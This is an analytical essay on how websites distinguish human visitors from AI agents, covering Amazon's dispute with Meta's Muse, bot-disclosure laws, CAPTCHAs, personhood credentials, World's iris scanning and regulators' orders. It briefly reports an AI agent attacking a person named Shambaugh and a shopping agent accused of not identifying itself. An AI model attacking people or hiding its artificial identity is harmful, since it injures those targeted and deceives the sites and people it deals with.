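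Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. The company cited security, privacy and transparency concerns, and had asked Meta to remove Amazon from the assistant entirely (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see people's passwords or payment methods.

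Some of these are good reasons to treat an agent differently from the person it acts for, because a customer who types in a password doesn't give a copy to another company. But Amazon's evidence of harm from Perplexity was weak. Amazon argued that the assistant might not pick the best price or delivery method, which the appeals court found too abstract. According to Perplexity, Amazon's own expert could not fully reproduce the security risks.

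SiliconANGLE (2025) suggested that Amazon was also motivated by the risk of losing tens of billions of dollars in advertising, because targeted adverts don't work unless people see them. Amazon also has its own shopping assistants. In this dispute, the person paying for an order is easy to identify, since the account contains the customer's name, card and address. Amazon wants control over how its customers shop, and even a perfect delegation token wouldn't settle whether it should have that control.

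### Laws that require bots to identify themselves

Disclosure laws don't settle the question either. California's 2018 bot law forbids people to use a bot to deceive someone in the state about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot does not break the law. DiResta points out that the law requires the operator, not the platform, to disclose the bot, and found no reported case of enforcement. The law would probably not have helped Shambaugh, because MJ Rathbun wasn't selling anything or trying to influence a vote.

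Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The provider is whoever develops the system and puts it on the market under their own name, so the duty may not apply to a private user who tells an agent to pose as human.

Both laws protect people from bots that pose as human. A shopping agent that fills in a form on an automated website may not interact with any person, so neither law clearly requires it to identify itself to the site. For now, sites that want agents to identify themselves have to rely on their terms of service and on incentives.

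### Who answers for this?

DiResta argues that online systems should be able to establish a chain of responsibility by verifying that an agent is automated, identifying whom it acts for, and confirming that it has revocable authority for the task. Under this approach, a service would check who is responsible for a visitor's actions rather than whether the visitor is human.

Where the worry is loss or damage, asking who authorised an action is more useful than asking whether a human performed it. A bank needs to know whether the customer authorised a payment, and who or what submitted it matters little. Delegation tokens are particularly useful here because they show whether an agent exceeded its authority or its principal gave it too much. The question would also have fit Shambaugh's case, in which an agent attacked him and its operator risked nothing.

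Naming the person an agent acts for deters abuse only if the penalty is large enough and can be collected. If courts caught one ticket broker in ten, the penalty for a resale like the $119,227 one in the FTC's case would have to exceed about $1.19 million to outweigh the revenue, ignoring what the broker paid for the tickets. A person who is abroad, bankrupt or using a stolen identity can't be made to pay it. Requiring every visitor to name someone who can be made to pay would also end anonymous browsing, and DiResta wants much of the internet to stay open to people without their proving anything about themselves.

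Making someone accountable for each account doesn't show how many people hold a view, either. The property developer with 1,000 accounts could openly accept responsibility for all of them and would still be only one opponent of the road. Unlike a signature from an AI company, World's tools can limit each principal to one voice.

Knowing who authorized an agent matters least where people want human attention. A survey company gains nothing from knowing which participant sent the agent that filled in its questionnaire. A group chat can ban agents, as DiResta's did, but the ban depends on members being honest or on someone detecting the agents.

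## Privacy, exclusion and control over access

Each approach burdens even a fan who wants two concert tickets and has done nothing wrong. Detection takes the fan's time and collects details of their computer. Credentials require an enrolment that some fans can't complete, and a site that judges conduct has to keep records of what its honest customers do.

### Lost time and false alarms

In 2021, Cloudflare estimated that people needed 32 seconds on average to solve a CAPTCHA. It assumed that each of 4.6 billion internet users saw one every ten days, which comes to about 470 years of human time per day. The solving time came from the company's own data, but the frequency was a guess, and Cloudflare was promoting a replacement. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine later timed more than 3,600 users of reCAPTCHA v2 and found lower solving times of just under two seconds for the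 checkbox and about ten for a grid of photographs.

*Personhood Credentials: Human-Centered Design Recommendation* (Ide and Sharma, 2025) cites a study in which only 48.5% of people solved a CAPTCHA on the first try. Blind people can't use picture-grid CAPTCHAs and depend on an audio version.

Checks that run in the background are quicker, but they may mistake disabled people for software. People who use screen readers, which read a page aloud, usually navigate with the keyboard, so a detector that treats a lack of mouse movement as a sign of automation could flag them. Vendors rarely publish how often this happens. The survey tests that Zhang and colleagues selected wrongly flagged 2.4% of people who took the survey in person. But those tests were not commercial detectors, and the figure doesn't show whether disabled people were flagged more often.

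Shared networks cause a different kind of error. In an example from Cloudflare, a site allows each visitor ten requests a second, and raises the limit to 100 for an address that it recognises as a VPN. If 200 people browse through that address, each gets one request every two seconds. Some may not know that they share an address, so they won't know how to fix the problem.

Even a detector that makes no mistakes reduces privacy. The screen size, fonts and processor details that help it spot an agent can also help it recognise a returning visitor, even one who has deleted their cookies. Cloudflare acknowledges that sites can use the same information for personalised advertising.

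### People who can't enrol

A credential could replace many of these checks with a single application. According to Freethink, Tobin South, one of Adler's co-authors, said applicants would have to show up in person or have a relationship with the government, such as a tax number. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity.

Biometric enrolment helps some people but excludes others. DiResta points out that some people don't have eyes or hands to scan, and that manual labour can wear fingerprints away. One of Ide and Sharma's interviewees said this had happened to their father, a construction worker. Another interviewee objected to having to travel to an Orb.

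Aadhaar, India's national ID system, provides the best evidence of what happens when biometric checks fail. DiResta cites reports that failed checks kept eligible people from getting food rations and welfare. In 2020, the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar published a randomised trial of fingerprint checks at ration shops in the state of Jharkhand. The checks alone did not reduce the diversion of food, and they cut benefits by 10% for people who had not previously registered an Aadhaar number.

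Ration shops repeat the check at each purchase, while a personhood credential may need only one scan. The scanner therefore has fewer chances to fail with a credential, but a single failure could shut someone out of every service that relies on the credential's issuer.

Judging accounts by their conduct doesn't exclude anyone in advance, but the service has to monitor everyone. In the earlier example of a million accounts, including 1,000 abusers, the service needed records on 999,000 honest users and wrongly flagged 9,990 of them. Such records can reveal whom people write to, when they are awake and how they pay. Anonymous credits avoid much of this monitoring, but they also prevent the site from making the comparisons that expose a broker's 49 accounts. Platforms publish little about how many honest users they punish by mistake, so it is hard to compare this harm with the inconvenience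 of a ten-second image CAPTCHA.

### What issuers could do with their power

DiResta argues that every kind of credential gives power to somebody, such as a state, a biometrics company or a device manufacturer. If people need a credential to work or bank, a failed login can stop them from doing either. Companies want their credentials used as widely as possible, and DiResta warns of a "personhood oligopoly" in which a few large issuers control access to economic or civic life.

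According to the conference organiser Proof of Talk, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected in August 2026 that an issuer could track each use of a credential and that an authoritarian government could pressure the issuer to cut off a user.

The first objection doesn't apply to the design that Adler and colleagues require, in which not even the issuer can link a person's uses of the credential. But issuers may not build it that way. The EFF's example was an EU age-verification app whose zero-knowledge features were enabled only in a closed demonstration version. A researcher also used a browser extension to make the app accept the same "over-18" token repeatedly.

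Better cryptography would not answer the second objection, because an issuer can always refuse to enrol someone or renew their credential. Short expiry dates make credentials harder to sell, but they also give the issuer more chances to refuse renewal.

Users can lose support even when nobody means to punish them. Rijo (2026) reported in *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10* that the identity company Yoti was withdrawing its app after Spain's data protection agency fined it €950,000 over biometric data. Existing users could keep the app but would receive no updates. Such a withdrawal does less damage when there are several issuers, if services accept the others and users have time to enrol again.

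### From optional to expected

Critics also worry that a voluntary credential will become compulsory, one service at a time. DiResta's main example is the US Social Security number, which the government introduced in 1936 to keep records for Social Security payments. In 1943, President Franklin D. Roosevelt ordered federal agencies to use it when they set up new systems for numbering people. Cards issued from 1946 carried a notice that they were not for identification, but the tax service adopted the number in 1962, and a 1970 law required banks to collect it. Private companies also used the number because nearly everyone had one.

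Aadhaar, which began as a unique ID number, expanded faster and became central to benefits, banking and insurance. In 2018, India's Supreme Court stopped banks and phone companies from requiring it, but allowed the government to keep requiring it for welfare and tax. Courts can reverse some of this expansion, though in this case they did so only after more than a billion people had enrolled.

Both numbers were useful partly because they let organisations link their records about a person. Personhood credentials give each service a different pseudonym, which removes that reason to adopt them. Organisations would still find it convenient to demand a credential once most people had one.

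World's credential is already spreading into workplaces. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, reported in October that World was offering to put Orbs in clients' offices so that workers could enrol for checks on Zoom calls. Some of the first financial firms involved, or their crypto arms, had bought World's cryptocurrency, so their interest is weak evidence of wider demand. Torpey doesn't report that any employer has made enrolment compulsory, but workers have a harder time refusing an employer than a website.

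The system was built to count people without naming them, but the Zoom check also examines their faces at work. According to Proof of Talk, it compares a signed image from enrolment with a live selfie and with the video that other participants see.

### What regulators decided about iris scans

A thief who obtained World's iris codes and could scan someone's eyes might be able to find out whether that person had enrolled. Giving the person a new credential would not prevent this, because people cannot replace their irises as they can a stolen password.

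World tries to limit the danger with multi-party computation, which splits each code between separate computers. Suppose one digit of a code is 5. The first computer stores a random digit, 8, and the second stores 7. These add up to 15, whose last digit is 5, but someone who sees only one of the numbers learns nothing about the original digit. The computers can compare a newcomer's code with older ones by calculating on their own pieces and combining only the result. The protection fails if somebody obtains all the pieces.

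European regulators have disputed whether the company handles this data lawfully. In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, ordered it to stop collecting data for up to three months and to block what it already had. The AEPD's *The Agency orders a precautionary measure* (2024) cites complaints that people received too little information, that the company had collected children's data and that users could not withdraw consent. In June, the company made a legally binding commitment not to resume until the Bavarian regulator reached a final decision, according to the AEPD's *Worldcoin commits to stop its activity in Spain* (2024).

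Bavaria's regulator, BayLDA, led the European investigation because the company had its main European base there. In December 2024, it ordered the company to set up a deletion procedure that complied with EU law, obtain explicit consent for certain steps and delete some records collected without a sufficient legal basis. The company said it would appeal. These details come from BayLDA's *First results of the "Worldcoin" investigation* (2024). Reuters' *Worldcoin must delete all iris scan data, watchdog says* (2024), based on a statement from the AEPD, described a broader deletion order, but the Bavarian release mentions only "certain data records".

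A right to deletion is hard to combine with a limit of one credential per person. If the issuer deletes all data derived from someone's iris scan, it can't recognise that person when they return, so they could enrol again and escape their old bans. To prevent this, the issuer would have to keep some of the data that the person asked it to delete.

Tools for Humanity says that its data becomes anonymous once it leaves the Orb. In January 2026, it told the AEPD that it planned to return to Spain, with a new location in Barcelona and rewards such as digital subscriptions instead of cryptocurrency. The agency replied in February with a formal warning, AEPD's *Advertencia* (2026). It said the iris code appears to be biometric data because the company uses it to check that a person is unique and has not registered before. It also said the company must choose the least intrusive of any equally effective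 methods and must consider one without biometrics.

The warning is only that the plans might break the law. The company postponed its return, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026). The company could argue that no alternative is equally effective, since passport checks also have gaps. But the AEPD's point about the code is persuasive, because a system that recognises eyes it has scanned before has to keep some information that depends on those eyes, however many pieces it splits that information into.

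Courts and regulators outside Europe have gone further. Proof of Talk cites press reports that a Kenyan court ordered the deletion of data on more than 300,000 people in 2025, partly because the company had offered them about 7,000 shillings in cryptocurrency to consent. Thailand's regulator ordered the deletion of data on about 1.2 million people.

### Would services demand names instead?

Defenders of credentials reply that the alternative may be worse. Adler and colleagues argue that strict identity checks are not private enough for many uses. Cloudflare expects that sites unable to control automated traffic will require an account to see anything, and that readers will lose offers such as "three free articles a month". It adds that "gates already exist", because platforms increasingly ask for identity and websites block shared proxies.

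There is good evidence that more services are checking who their visitors are. Since 2025, the UK has required pornography sites to check visitors' ages, and Australia has required large social media platforms to keep out children under 16. EU countries must offer citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, and businesses legally required to identify their customers will have to accept it. But the UK scrapped its own digital ID scheme in July 2026, after nearly three million people signed a petition against it, according to Proof of Talk.

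This evidence supports only part of the defenders' argument. Most of these checks come from child-safety laws or existing duties to identify customers, and an anonymous proof of personhood would satisfy neither. An anonymous proof of age could satisfy the child-safety laws, but a government may launch such a system before its privacy features work, as happened with the EU app.

Private proofs of personhood could also lead to more checks overall. Suppose a news site earns $2 from each visitor and loses 20 cents per visitor to bots. If asking for a passport would drive away 30% of visitors, the site would lose 60 cents per visitor to save 20, so it wouldn't ask. If a one-tap proof of personhood drove away only 3%, the site would lose just six cents, so adding the check would make sense. Private proofs would therefore protect privacy on sites that would otherwise demand a passport, but add a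 check on sites that would otherwise have none.

Cloudflare concedes that when a system lets visitors prove something, sites can start to require that proof. It still prefers such systems to fingerprinting because visitors can see what proof a site requests.

### What people say they would accept

In a survey that DiResta and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology ran in November 2025, over three-quarters of respondents were willing to use credentials with banks or medical providers, but only about a quarter would do so on social media. DiResta said the survey would be released soon, but it does not appear to have been published in full by early December 2026, so the sample size and exact questions remain unclear.

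Public First's *The Inhuman Internet* (2026) seems to find the opposite. Three-quarters of its respondents wanted to interact online only with verified humans, and nearly 70% said they would use platforms that require verification. The report argues that the internet needs a way to prove humanness, and the responses may depend on how the survey described verification. People may also want others to be verified more than they want to enroll themselves.

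People can support a check without trusting whoever runs it. Fortune (2026) reported that 74% of 1,000 US adults surveyed supported age-verification laws for social media, although most doubted that the laws would work. In a separate Center for Democracy & Technology poll of 1,008 US adults, 74% were concerned about the privacy and security of personal data held by government agencies, according to MeriTalk.

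Ide and Sharma's 23 interviews help explain these mixed feelings. Most participants had never heard of personhood credentials, but a short video seemed to make the basic idea clear. Afterwards, the share who could identify the main goal rose from 85% to 100%. Doubts about privacy remained, and one participant preferred email because "I know what they are keeping", although an email address reveals more than a well-designed credential would.

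The 23 participants in Ide and Sharma's *Verifying Humanness* generally trusted governments most to issue credentials, but their preference depended on the service. For social media, they favoured private companies with oversight because they didn't want a government credential to add "another layer of surveillance". For health and finance, they leaned towards supervised non-profits or regulated companies. The sample is too small to show how common these views are, and most participants had degrees, but their answers support offering a choice of issuers.

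People probably can't make that choice on privacy grounds. *The Importance of Being Earnest* describes three randomised trials with 1,457 people in a pretend data marketplace. Participants became more willing to trust a service and share their data when they read that it used multi-party computation, but also when they read that it used a privacy technology the researchers had made up. Since ordinary users can't tell a real safeguard from an imaginary one, they depend on auditors and regulators to check.

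### Can anyone still build a browser?

Cloudflare proposes that any new way of controlling access must still let anyone, anywhere in the world, build their own device and browser, use any operating system and reach the web. It writes that "we should stop" if approval from particular device manufacturers became the only workable signal.

Device attestation, which lets a device prove where it came from, is the clearest danger. It works as follows:

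1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in a chip at the factory.
2. When a site asks for proof, the chip signs a statement about the device and sometimes about the software it is running.
3. The site, or a company it trusts, checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key.

Home-built computers and many older devices have no key that the site would recognise. Attestation therefore passes Cloudflare's test only if visitors can choose another method. Google proposed a version for browsers, called Web Environment Integrity, in 2023, but dropped it within months after critics objected that it would threaten the open web. Compulsory attestation would also be a poor check for humans because, as DiResta points out, it shows that a credential came from a trusted device, not that a human is using the device. A site that required it could admit an agent on an ordinary phone and turn away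 a person with a home-built laptop.

Biometric credentials can pass the device part of the test if any phone or browser can store and present them. World has published the Orb's hardware design, but it can accept enrolment scans only from Orbs it trusts, because the owner of a home-built one could feed it pictures of eyes that don't exist. The restriction therefore moves from the visitor's device to the scanner. The AEPD also noted that users seem to reach their own data only through the company's app. Anyone who can't reach an Orb, or whose eyes it can't scan, can't enrol, so a site that accepted only World ID would fail the test.

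Signing agents is more open in principle, because Web Bot Auth lets anyone sign their agent's requests without asking a manufacturer. People who browse by hand don't have to sign anything. But each site or its security provider decides which signed agents to admit. If large sites accepted agents from only five AI companies, a programmer could follow the standard exactly and still be shut out. Cloudflare, which wrote the test and keeps a list of verified bots, would control much of that decision.
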